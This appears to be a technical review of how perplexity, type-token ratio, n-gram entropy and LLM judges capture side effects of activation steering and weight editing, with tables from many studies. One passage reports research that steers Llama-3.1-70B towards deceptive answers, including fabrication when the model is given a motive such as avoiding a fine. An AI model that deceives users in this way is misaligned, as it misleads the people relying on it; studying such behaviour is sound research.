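The correlation between perplexity and quality depends on which texts are included. Zhang and colleagues list two nonsensical, two reasonable and two repetitive examples. If the reasonable ones count as good and the other four as bad, the rank correlation between perplexity and quality is zero. Without the two repetitive examples, perplexity perfectly separates the reasonable texts from the nonsensical ones.

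The turning point of 7 applies to one model scoring its own text and shouldn't be used as a general threshold. The share of texts beyond it is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 in the ordinary way, fewer than 0.5% of the outputs were beyond that point. Perplexity can work well on unaltered models but fail on steered ones, because strong steering makes repetitive loops common.

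Text can also have suspiciously low perplexity without looping. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tests models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. Under GPT-2, the human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69, and the output of two smaller models had about 27, but Mistral-7B's output had only 9.03. The paper interprets this as over-smooth writing, though it acknowledges that a difference in register could explain part of it. For this task, closeness to the human perplexity is a better guide than low perplexity.

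### Single texts and averages

The studies also differ in that Graham and colleagues compared individual sentences, while Macocco and colleagues compared averages. Averaging usually strengthens a correlation by removing noise, so this difference alone would probably push the results in the opposite direction.

But an average can hide damage that lowers some scores and raises others. If half of a damaged model's outputs are loops with a perplexity of 4 and the other half are word salad with a perplexity of 30, the average is 17, about the same as for the rabbit story. Reporting the spread of the scores, or plotting them, would reveal the problem.

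The 48 averages also mix eight versions of four models. The versions trained to follow instructions mostly resisted steering and stayed fluent, but they also tended to have higher perplexity because they wrote shorter texts with a richer vocabulary. Across models, high perplexity therefore partly went together with high fluency. This could have cancelled out an ordinary relationship within each model, where worse text has higher perplexity. An intervention study compares a model with itself before the intervention, so the relevant correlation is the one within each model, which Macocco and colleagues don't report.

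They suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their own result does little to support this, since the zero correlation came from comparing averages for whole models and methods. With 48 data points, though, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.28 in either direction.

The 0.94 correlation has a similar weakness. The 80 sentences came from four methods, some of which produce far more natural text than others. For example, GPT-4o composes whole sentences, while the basic token-swapping method often leaves fragments. A measure that only told the methods apart could get a fairly high correlation even if it ranked sentences from the same method poorly.

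There is some evidence that, under mild steering, perplexity within one model rises as judged fluency falls. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, the unsteered model had the lowest mean perplexity and the highest fluency score from GPT-4o, 4.16 out of 5. Both kinds of steering raised perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered fluency by just under 0.2.

### The choice of scorer

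A poor scoring model could also explain why perplexity sometimes fails. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) provide a useful test of this in *Intervention Lens*, where they scored the same texts with two models. They took the internal representation of a short biography, erased or swapped the person's gender in it, and used another model to turn the result back into text. As a baseline, they rebuilt the biographies from unchanged representations.

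| Text | Perplexity under Mistral-7B | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Rebuilt, no intervention | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| Gender erased | 18.82 (+3.6%) | 53.42 (+1.6%) |
| Gender swapped | 18.29 (+0.7%) | 51.55 (−2.0%) |
| Gender swapped, stronger push | 19.14 (+5.3%) | 48.84 (−7.1%) |

The percentages are changes relative to the rebuilt biographies. The strongest intervention looks the most harmful under Mistral-7B and the least harmful under GPT-2. Shan and Mueller's scorer is a larger version of GPT-2, and some of their average changes, such as the 4% rise after they ablated correlation features, are small enough that another scorer might have reversed the sign.

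Mistral-7B and GPT-2 agreed on the larger differences in perplexity, and both gave the rewritten biographies a much lower perplexity than the originals, but human annotators did not prefer the rewrites. When the intervention changed a woman's biography into a man's, annotators found the original more readable in 71 of 100 pairs and the rewrite more readable in 21. With the stronger intervention, the count was 76 to 14. When a man's biography was changed into a woman's, preferences were about even.

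The annotators compared the rewrites with the originals, so some of the lost readability may come from the rebuilding step. But that step should affect both directions about equally, so the gap between the directions suggests that the intervention also reduced readability. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.23), so their individual verdicts are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a margin of 76 to 14.

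Adding a second scorer is therefore a limited safeguard. It can expose small differences that depend on the choice of model, but if both scorers give better scores to predictable text, both will be wrong in the same way. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a comparison in which two likelihood-based evaluators gave consistent results while the outputs had a repetition problem, which a measure of token variety can also miss. This comparison and the result from Bhalla and colleagues, where one model did both jobs, make the scorer an unlikely explanation for the main conflict and loops a better one.

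### Type-token ratio, repetition counts and judges

Type-token ratio did far better than perplexity in the study by Macocco and colleagues, and it takes almost no computation. It is well suited to checking steered models, which usually fail by repeating themselves. The looping carrot text has 18 words but only three different ones, a ratio of 0.17.

Type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total, misses failures that perplexity detects. The sentence about shingles and fever headaches has 11 words, all different, so it gets the maximum ratio of 1. "What is the sound of the carrot?" uses "the" twice and gets 0.86. Type-token ratio would probably have been a poor guide in the data from Graham and colleagues, where failures look like the shingles sentence.

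The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur. An intervention that made a model write shorter answers would therefore raise the ratio even if the writing got no better. Length may also account for part of the 0.81, since the models trained to follow instructions wrote shorter and more fluent texts. Researchers can control for length by computing the ratio over a fixed number of words.

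The judge's instructions may also have contributed to the agreement, since they give "incomprehensible or repetitive" as examples of text that deserves a zero. A measure of repetition was therefore bound to agree with the judge to some extent, though most readers would presumably penalise repetition too. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will remain sensitive enough for gentler methods that damage fluency without making the model repeat itself.

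Counting repetition separately from other damage reveals differences that perplexity alone cannot. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, reports a repetition rate and a gibberish rate alongside perplexity. One version of its steering produced the least repetition, and another produced the least gibberish. Anyone counting repetition must decide what qualifies as a repeat. In one output from Bhalla and colleagues, the model wrote "in the midst of the forest, in the midst of the trees", which a program that checks only for the same word twice in a row would miss.

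LLM judges can detect both loops and word salad, and they are good at ranking methods. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, had 23 people rate 296 responses from four steering methods and an unsteered model. On a score that combined fluency with two other ratings, the people and the LLM judge ranked all five in the same order. But the judge was stricter about fluency, so a cutoff based on its scores would reject texts that people accept.

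Ranking five averages is also much easier than scoring single texts, on which judges can make bad mistakes. One steered model in the study by Bhalla and colleagues wrote about going to a beginner class and then repeated "initially" until it ran out of tokens. The judge gave this a 5 for coherence, the same score it gave to an ordinary but rambling passage about practising yoga for seven years. That judge was a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Macocco and colleagues got closer agreement with people when the judge gave its score before its explanation, which also reduced the tokens needed per text from about 150 to 10.

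Human ratings are less reliable for badly damaged text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings of comprehensibility varied considerably, especially under stronger steering, and also depended on the prompt. A judge may therefore disagree with one person about a heavily steered text but agree with another. Averaging several people's ratings of each text, as Graham and colleagues did, gives a much more reliable standard than the single rating that most texts received from Macocco and colleagues.

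### Eight lines of labels

None of these comparisons used lists of labels, and their results don't transfer easily to such lists. Repetition in a story is usually a sign of damage, but a list of eight names with a race after each has to repeat the same few labels and the dash between name and label.

In the earlier invented example, which has eight names from four racial groups, an undamaged list contains eight different names and four different labels among its 16 words. Its type-token ratio is therefore 12/16, or 0.75.

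| Output | Change in perplexity | Valid-label rate | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | – | 100% | 0.75 |
| Eight different invalid words | +18% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Right labels plus stray punctuation | +58% | 100% | 0.75 |
| One invalid word throughout | −21% | 0% | 0.56 |
| One permitted label throughout | −23% | 100% | 0.56 |

An output with no valid labels gets the best ratio. The ratio falls when the model gives every name the same label, but a correct list would also score 0.56 if all eight people were recorded as White. When the labels are "Male" and "Female", even a list that uses both can't score above 0.63.

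An LLM judge with ordinary fluency instructions could make a similar mistake. The judges in the studies by Macocco and colleagues and in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* had instructions to penalise repetition, so they might have marked down a perfect list. A researcher could write new instructions that describe the required format, but would then have to compare the judge's ratings of lists with people's ratings, since its record on stories is weak evidence of how well it judges lists. The judge would also need the recorded races to catch a wrong label, because "Ming - Hispanic" is as fluent as "Ming - Asian".

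Repetition counts work well here if the program counts whole lines. The prompt names each person once, so no line should appear twice, and a model that keeps repeating "editor - White" will fail. The count won't catch a model that gives every person the same label, because the names still differ. To catch that, the program has to count how often each label appears and compare the totals with those from the list before the intervention or, better, with the recorded races.

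A program can also measure untidy formatting by removing the name, the dash and the label from each line and counting the tokens left. In the example with stray punctuation, 16 of the 64 tokens would remain. Unlike perplexity, this count doesn't depend on a scoring model or change when the labels become more repetitive.

Perplexity is still a useful warning of damage that nobody thought to write a rule for. Each of Shan and Mueller's occupation tasks has only 41 lists, so a researcher could also read every output in under an hour.

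## Steering experiments that track fluency and other side effects

Researchers who steer a model have to choose a steering strength, and perplexity at one strength is a poor predictor of perplexity at the next. Increasing the strength does little harm with some steering directions but makes the model unusable with others. Fluency scores can also miss a common side effect of steering, where the model writes well but barely addresses the question.

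### Perplexity at three strengths

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards and away from deceptive answers. Each prompt gave the model a fact, such as an accident at a factory, and then a question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user ("instructed"), while others only gave it a motive, such as avoiding a fine ("spontaneous"). Each steering direction was the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest answers, taken either at the last token of the prompt or across the response. Luikham scaled the directions to the same length and added each one at 14 layers and at every token.

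Without steering, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 4.81. The table shows how perplexity rose with steering strength for five of the directions. "Fabrication" means making something up, and "omission" means leaving something out.

| Direction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from fabrication (instructed, last prompt token) | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Away from fabrication (instructed, response) | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |
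| Towards fabrication (instructed, last prompt token) | 5.78 | 9.12 | 15.84 |
| Towards fabrication (spontaneous, response) | 5.52 | 9.35 | 35.50 |
| Towards omission (spontaneous, response) | 6.16 | 56.78 | 11,146 |
| Random directions | 4.86–4.94 | 5.12–5.32 | 5.67–6.09 |

The first two directions have the same purpose and come from the same kind of prompt. They differ only in which tokens supplied the activations, yet at the highest strength one perplexity is 20 times the other. Of the next two directions, the spontaneous one looks slightly safer at strength 0.5, but at 1.5 its perplexity is more than twice as high as the other's.

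Extrapolating from the first perplexity value can badly underestimate the later ones. Suppose the rise in the logarithm of perplexity is proportional to the square of the strength, so that tripling the strength makes the rise nine times as large. For the first direction in the table, this rule predicts a perplexity of 10.2 at strength 1.5, fairly close to the actual 13.85. For the omission direction, it predicts 45, but the actual value is 11,146.

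A likely reason is that a larger push moves the activations outside their usual range, and each of the 14 layers receives activations that the earlier layers have already shifted. How soon problems start depends on the direction as well as the size of the push, since random directions of the same length never raised perplexity above 6.09.

The intended effect doesn't keep growing with strength. On prompts that gave the model only a motive to deceive, an LLM judge scored fabrication at 6.2 out of 100 without steering. Steering with the instructed direction from the last prompt token raised this to 61.4 and then 84.8 as strength increased, but the score fell to 78.7 at the highest strength. That last increase in strength also raised perplexity by 74%. Steering away from fabrication with the direction from spontaneous responses cut the score to 2.3 at strength 0.5, but raised it to 20.4 at strength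 1 and 35.8 at strength 1.5.

Corpus perplexity was also a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers. With the second direction in the table, perplexity at strength 1 was ten times the baseline, but the judge gave the answers an average coherence score of 100 out of 100. At strength 1.5, two directions towards fabrication had perplexities of 15.84 and 15.22, and their answers scored 95 and 68. The judge was lenient with damaged text, but that doesn't explain a 27-point gap at almost the same perplexity.

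The strength of steering also depends on how often it is applied. *A Coin Flip Per Token* describes a method that steers each token with a fixed probability. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering every token. In a small Gemma model, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens. But the best steering magnitude was larger when fewer tokens were steered, so a researcher who changes the share has to search for the best magnitude again.

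### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both the direction in which the activation points and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two. They replaced each activation with

y = βr × ( γs + √(1 − γ²) × v )

Here r is the activation's original length, s is the unit vector in the steering direction, and v is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. γ sets the angle between the new activation and s. They are perpendicular at γ = 0 and point the same way at γ = 1. β multiplies the length, so β = 1 leaves it unchanged.

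The experiments covered seven models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, using steering directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, followed by the change in the intended behaviour in percentage points.

| Angle setting γ | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 / +2.0 | 1.10 / +1.6 | 1.12 / +0.8 |
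| 0.3 | 1.76 / +6.5 | 1.71 / +6.0 | 1.69 / +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 / +6.7 | 7.98 / +6.7 | 6.21 / +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 / +2.3 | 151.8 / +3.5 | 83.5 / +4.8 |

At γ = 0.5, increasing the activation's length from 0.9 to 1.2 times its original value reduced perplexity by 37% but changed the intended effect by less than a point. Researchers therefore can't infer either measure from the other. Classifiers trained on the activations help explain why. They recognised the concepts almost as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but did little better than chance from its length.

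The practical benefit is smaller than it looks. Length made the largest difference to perplexity at γ = 0.7, where even the lowest perplexity was 83 times the baseline and the text was presumably useless. The effect there changed by only 2.5 points, although this doubled a small gain. At γ = 0.3, a more sensible setting, length hardly affected perplexity.

The middle column is also a strength sweep. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the effect by 0.7 points and made perplexity almost five times as high, and raising it further halved the effect. Checking only one strength could again be misleading for the largest model. Its perplexity ratio was slightly better than average at γ = 0.1 (1.08 versus 1.10) but three times the average at γ = 0.7, where it reached 453.

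Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room for information, and the geometry makes this plausible. If an activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, turning it to γ = 0.7 without changing its length shrinks its original content to 71% of its former size (√(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71). Making the activation 20% longer raises this to 86%. Adding the steering vector instead leaves the original content at full size and makes the whole activation 40% longer. When Aparin and Gaintseva used addition to turn every token to the same angle, perplexity at high strengths was indeed much lower than with a fixed length.

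Activation length mattered much less in the most common form of steering, which adds the same vector to every token. Shrinking the activations back to their original length afterwards made little difference to perplexity or to the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva also compared two methods that preserved length and reached the same average angle. At high strengths, one had a far higher perplexity, apparently because it spread the rotation differently across tokens. Methods with the same average strength can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they do.

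### Prompting compared with activation steering

A sweep shows a method's side effects, but not whether something simpler would have worked. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 activation-steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The paper applied its 15-metric test suite, SteerScope, to Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring a chosen concept, one of 500, into its answers to ordinary requests.

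One of the 15 metrics measures the intended effect, 11 measure side effects, and three cover other languages and the data needed to build the intervention. The side effects include losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and changes in social bias and refusal of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues put the 11 side-effect metrics on a common scale and averaged them, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of each metric's range.

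Some activation-steering methods had a stronger effect than the better prompting method, but all of those also had worse side effects. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the effect by 1.30 points on a 0–2 scale in the larger model, but worsened average side effects by 0.12. It also beat prompting on an older score that combines effect, relevance and fluency, and lost its advantage only when the comparison included the other side effects.

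This result could depend on how much each side effect counts, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of the draws for each model had no method that beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The comparison probably favours prompting because it is easy to ask a model to mention a topic. Its results may not extend to behaviours that are hard to describe or that a model resists when asked. Yang and colleagues also applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, and some methods might do better at other layers. A researcher can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, an advantage the comparison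 doesn't reflect.

Side effects generally grew with the steering effect, but weak steering sometimes slightly improved the smaller model's score on the MMLU knowledge test. Steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so a small disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain. A researcher who tested only weak steering could conclude that steering makes the model more knowledgeable.

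The methods also ranked differently depending on the side effect measured. The rate at which a model refused harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics. An average or a single bias score can hide such differences. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate metrics masked this.

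### Fluent answers that ignore the request

Suppose a user asks how to remove a coffee stain, and a model steered towards gymnastics writes a paragraph about the parallel bars. Every sentence is grammatical, so a fluency judge will rate it highly. A scoring model that isn't given the request could also assign the paragraph a low perplexity. The paragraph is the free-text counterpart of an invalid label because it is sensible English but doesn't answer the request.

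SteerScope measures this with a separate score for instruction relevance. An LLM judge reads the request and the answer and gives 2 if they are clearly related, 1 if they are slightly related and 0 if they are unrelated. Another prompt tells the judge to score fluency from 0 to 2 and ignore relevance. The table shows results for the smaller Gemma model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score. The first number in each cell is for requests in English, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All numbers are changes from the unsteered model in the same language.

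| Method | Gain in effect | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| One fixed prompt | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
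| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

LoReFT learns a small set of directions for editing activations. In English it lost 0.04 points of fluency, or 2% of the scale, and 0.42 points of relevance, or 21%. FLAS, which uses a second network to turn a description of the concept into an intervention, lost 0.15 points of fluency and 0.67 points of relevance. A researcher who allowed a 10% loss of fluency would have accepted both methods. DiffMean, the difference between two average activations, is the only method in the table that lost about as much fluency as relevance in English.

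An average loss of 0.42 could mean that 21% of the answers fell from 2 to 0, or that 42% fell by one point. These are different problems, because an answer that scores 1 is still somewhat related to the request. The share of answers that score 0 would be closer to an invalid-label rate, and researchers could easily report it with the average.

Some of the lost relevance came from the instructions. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if it is unrelated to the question or makes no sense. In the larger model, this prompt lowered relevance by 0.51 and slightly improved fluency. The training examples for methods such as LoReFT came from a model given a similar instruction, which allowed answers that weren't fully coherent. A loss of relevance is therefore weak evidence that steering has broken something inside the model, although an irrelevant answer is equally unhelpful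 to the user whatever its cause.

Relevance scores, like valid-label rate, don't measure whether an answer is correct. The judge is told to consider only the topic, so an answer that recommends bleach for a coffee stain on a wool jumper can get the top score, even though bleach damages wool. To check whether the advice is good, researchers need a reference answer or a judge instructed to evaluate it.

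### Requests in other languages

Steering's effect often carried over to other languages better than answer quality did. Of the 13 methods with a clear overall benefit in English on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

HyperSteer, which also uses a second network to build its intervention, had almost the same effect in English and in the other languages, but outside English its loss of relevance doubled and its loss of fluency almost tripled. A researcher who checked the side effects in English but only the effect in Korean would have missed this. In the larger model, its loss of relevance also rose, from 0.44 to 0.82.

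FLAS seems to be an exception because its loss of relevance was smaller outside English, but its steering effect also fell by more than half. The smaller loss is probably due to the weaker steering, which is less likely to pull answers off topic. Side effects are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the steering effect.

In the smaller model, the prompt written for each concept held up best, keeping its full effect while its loss of relevance rose only from 0.11 to 0.20. In the larger model, A-PSR kept its overall benefit across languages about as well as the prompt did, so the advantage of prompting here depends on the model and the method.

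### Wrong answers or unreadable ones

When steering lowers a model's test score, the model may be choosing wrong answers or failing to give an answer that a program can read. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) studied Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses which sparse-autoencoder features to change. They steered two Llama models with 14 such descriptions and had the models reason through 171 MMLU questions before answering.

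| | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama (8B), accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Smaller Llama (8B), coherence (1–5) | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Larger Llama (70B), accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Larger Llama (70B), coherence (1–5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

Auto Steer reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, compared with the same models without steering. The abstract gives a drop from 66% to 46% for the smaller model, but that compares Auto Steer with prompting.

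Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as a miss if it was wrong or if it lacked the tag that marks the final choice, and they don't report the two separately. The smaller model's published accuracy therefore fits two explanations. If its tagged answers were still right 64.1% of the time, missing tags in 28% of its responses would explain the whole drop in accuracy. If every response had a tag, the share of wrong answers must have risen from 36% to 54%.

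The coherence scores leave unclear how much of the loss came from unreadable answers and how much from wrong ones. Sprejer and colleagues say that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent responses, which suggests that unreadable answers caused part of the loss. But responses with coherence scores near 1 were still right 30–35% of the time, so many must have contained a readable answer. Perhaps half had a tag and those were as accurate as usual, which would give 32%, or perhaps nearly all had one and the model was doing little better than guessing among four options.

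Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.3 in both models, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. A coherence score is a useful warning about a batch of answers, but it only weakly predicts whether any one answer is right.

Results also varied widely around the average. Steering the smaller model to be persuasive left its accuracy at 61.4%, but steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, and the sweeps above suggest that somewhat weaker steering could have done far less damage.

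In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the most probable of the listed options as the steered model's answer, so no answer could be unreadable. On general tests including MMLU, two methods that steer along the main axis of variation in the activations clearly lowered the accuracy of Llama models. Since every answer was one of the listed options, those losses must have come from wrong choices. Steering can therefore change which option a model gives the highest probability, though this doesn't prove that Auto Steer did so.

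The study also set pass marks for the intended effect, general ability and robustness to changes in the prompt, and applied each method at one fixed strength. In the refusal tests, CAA, a method that adds a simple difference vector, passed the ability check on all four models in the comparison. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which also adds a vector, failed it on all four. Their benefits were similar in the smallest Llama model, where CAA raised accuracy on the refusal task from 66% to 78% and ITI raised it to 82%. Neither method passed the check on the intended effect for any model.

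Scoring the options also has a weakness, because it always returns an answer. In one robustness test, Ding and colleagues encoded the prompts in Base64, a format that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The average probability of the target answer fell to about 0.5 for every model and method they list, which is what guessing between two options would give. They treat this as evidence that steering is brittle, but the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions with or without steering. The results they list for this test don't include an unsteered model.

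SteerScope also scores MMLU from the probabilities of the options, so it can't detect when a steered model still ranks the right option highest but no longer writes a legible answer. Scoring the same model on its written answers as well would help separate this failure from a loss of knowledge, although reasoning before the answer could also change the result. For Auto Steer, Sprejer and colleagues have published their code and results, so anyone can count the missing tags directly if the saved files include the full responses.

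## Evidence from edits to model weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit is permanent, so each new edit is made to a model that earlier edits have already changed. Researchers sometimes make thousands of edits to correct or update facts, so slight damage from each one can add up.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix W as a store of facts. The activation for a subject, such as "Pierre Curie", is a key k, and the matrix returns the value Wk. To change Curie's field from physics to medicine, ROME finds a value v* that produces the new answer, then alters W so that Curie's key returns v*. For any other key q, the edited matrix returns

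Wq + (v* − Wk) × (a·q ÷ a·k)

where a is computed from k and from the keys that are common in ordinary text. For Curie's own key, the last fraction is 1. For unrelated keys it should be close to zero, but it is rarely exactly zero, so an edit leaks slightly into other prompts. If a·k is very small, the leak can be enormous.

### A fluency score based on repeated phrases

Meng and colleagues measured fluency with n-gram entropy, which depends on how varied the two-word and three-word phrases in a text are. If f(k) is the share of phrases that are phrase k, the entropy is

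H = −Σ f(k) × log₂ f(k)

The score is zero if a text repeats one phrase throughout. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives the weights as 2/3 for two-word phrases and 4/3 for three-word phrases. Dividing by their sum, 2, gives a weighted average of H₂/3 + 2H₃/3. Published scores are usually around 620, which fits this average multiplied by 100.

Here are the scores for four invented ten-word texts:

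| Text | H₂ | H₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He studied medicine he studied medicine he studied medicine he | 1.58 | 1.56 | 157 |
| Pierre Curie was a physician who discovered the first vaccine | 3.17 | 3.00 | 306 |
| Pierre Curie was a physicist who helped to discover radium | 3.17 | 3.00 | 306 |
| Vaccine the who Curie first a discovered was physician Pierre | 3.17 | 3.00 | 306 |

The false sentence, the true one and the scrambled one all score 306, the maximum for ten words. The maximum rises with length, to about 596 for 64 words and 662 for 100, so scores for texts of different lengths aren't comparable.

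Real edits show the same weakness. An editor called MEND barely changed the entropy of GPT-2 XL's text, from 626.6 to 624.2, but the share of related subjects for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 78% to 38%. After the edit about Curie, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. Entropy can also miss a loss of fluency. Fifteen volunteers tended to find text from ROME less fluent than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, although the two entropies were almost identical (621.9 and 621.4).

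N-gram entropy catches severe repetition, and researchers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports it alongside six tests of general ability.

### Collapse after a single edit

The strongest case for perplexity comes from *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. The study used ROME to insert false facts from a set of 21,919 into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, starting from the original model for each edit. It then measured corpus perplexity, which is the edited model's perplexity on human text. A few edits raised it enormously. The 30 models with the highest perplexity all did much worse on three standard tests, and one that was prompted for text wrote nonsense.

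To test the relationship more generally, they used several editing methods to make 23 versions of each of three models, each version with a different perplexity. Twenty versions ranged from the original perplexity to about 1,000, and the other three went up to about 50,000. Higher perplexity on 1,000 English sentences went with worse performance on every task, and every rank correlation was significant at the 1% level. With 23 versions, significance at that level requires a correlation of at least about 0.5 in magnitude.

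This is good evidence about severe damage but provides little evidence about small changes. The lower perplexity levels were roughly 50 points apart, and the unedited models had perplexities between 37 and 68, so even the mildest damage would typically have raised perplexity by well over half. Shan and Mueller's average increases were all smaller than that.

The experimenters treated a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. By this standard, a single ROME edit destroyed GPT-J in 85 cases, GPT-2 XL in 77 and Llama2-7b in 21. That is less than 0.4% of the facts for any model, so an average over all edits could easily hide them. They also made 107 edits in a row to Llama2-7b, using either ordinary facts or "hard" ones that had caused collapse in at least one model:

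| Llama2-7b | Perplexity | Physical common sense | Predicting a passage's last word | Answering factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.25 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary facts | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| ROME, hard facts | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |

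Guessing would score 50% on the common-sense test and zero on the other two. Perplexity ranks the models sensibly, but the threshold of 1,000 is far too lenient for some purposes. MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, left perplexity at a tenth of the threshold, yet the model lost 94% of its accuracy on factual questions. The study recommends perplexity for spotting drastic changes, and these results support only that use.

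A normal perplexity also doesn't show that an edit worked. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 73 after the 107 hard edits, close to its original 68, but only 23 of the edits succeeded.

### The error in ROME's code

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found single edits that disabled a model, and attributed them to a fundamental limitation of ROME. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later traced the problem instead to the denominator a·k, where the published code mixed two versions of the subject's key, one averaged over texts with other words before the subject and one with nothing before it.

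For most subjects the two keys were similar. But in nearly all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapses, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, where these models' activations are unusual. In those cases the denominator for GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04, compared with 9.60 in normal cases, so the edit changed the weights far too much.

Using the averaged key throughout reduced the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8, but only 5% of these edits succeeded. Putting random text before the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%, so an edit could appear to fail or succeed depending on the prompt, even though the edited model's perplexity was near normal.

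*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the error and released new code. The original collapse is still easy to reproduce. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an edit placing China in Antarctica raised perplexity fifty-fold, while normal edits barely changed it.

### Perplexity after a thousand edits

Correcting the code doesn't prevent damage from building up over many edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a model's edits and general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated rapidly until almost nothing was left. A check after the first few rounds would have missed this collapse.

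The most useful recent test of perplexity is in Anand (2026), *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*. Anand made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and measured perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and AlphaEdit is a method related to ROME that is designed to protect knowledge that isn't being edited.

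| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% |
| MEMIT, with answers shuffled among the facts | 14.65 | 28.25% |
| Strong random noise in the weights | 25.97 | 37.25% |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 28.96 | 62.75% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50% |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 39.23 | 61.00% |

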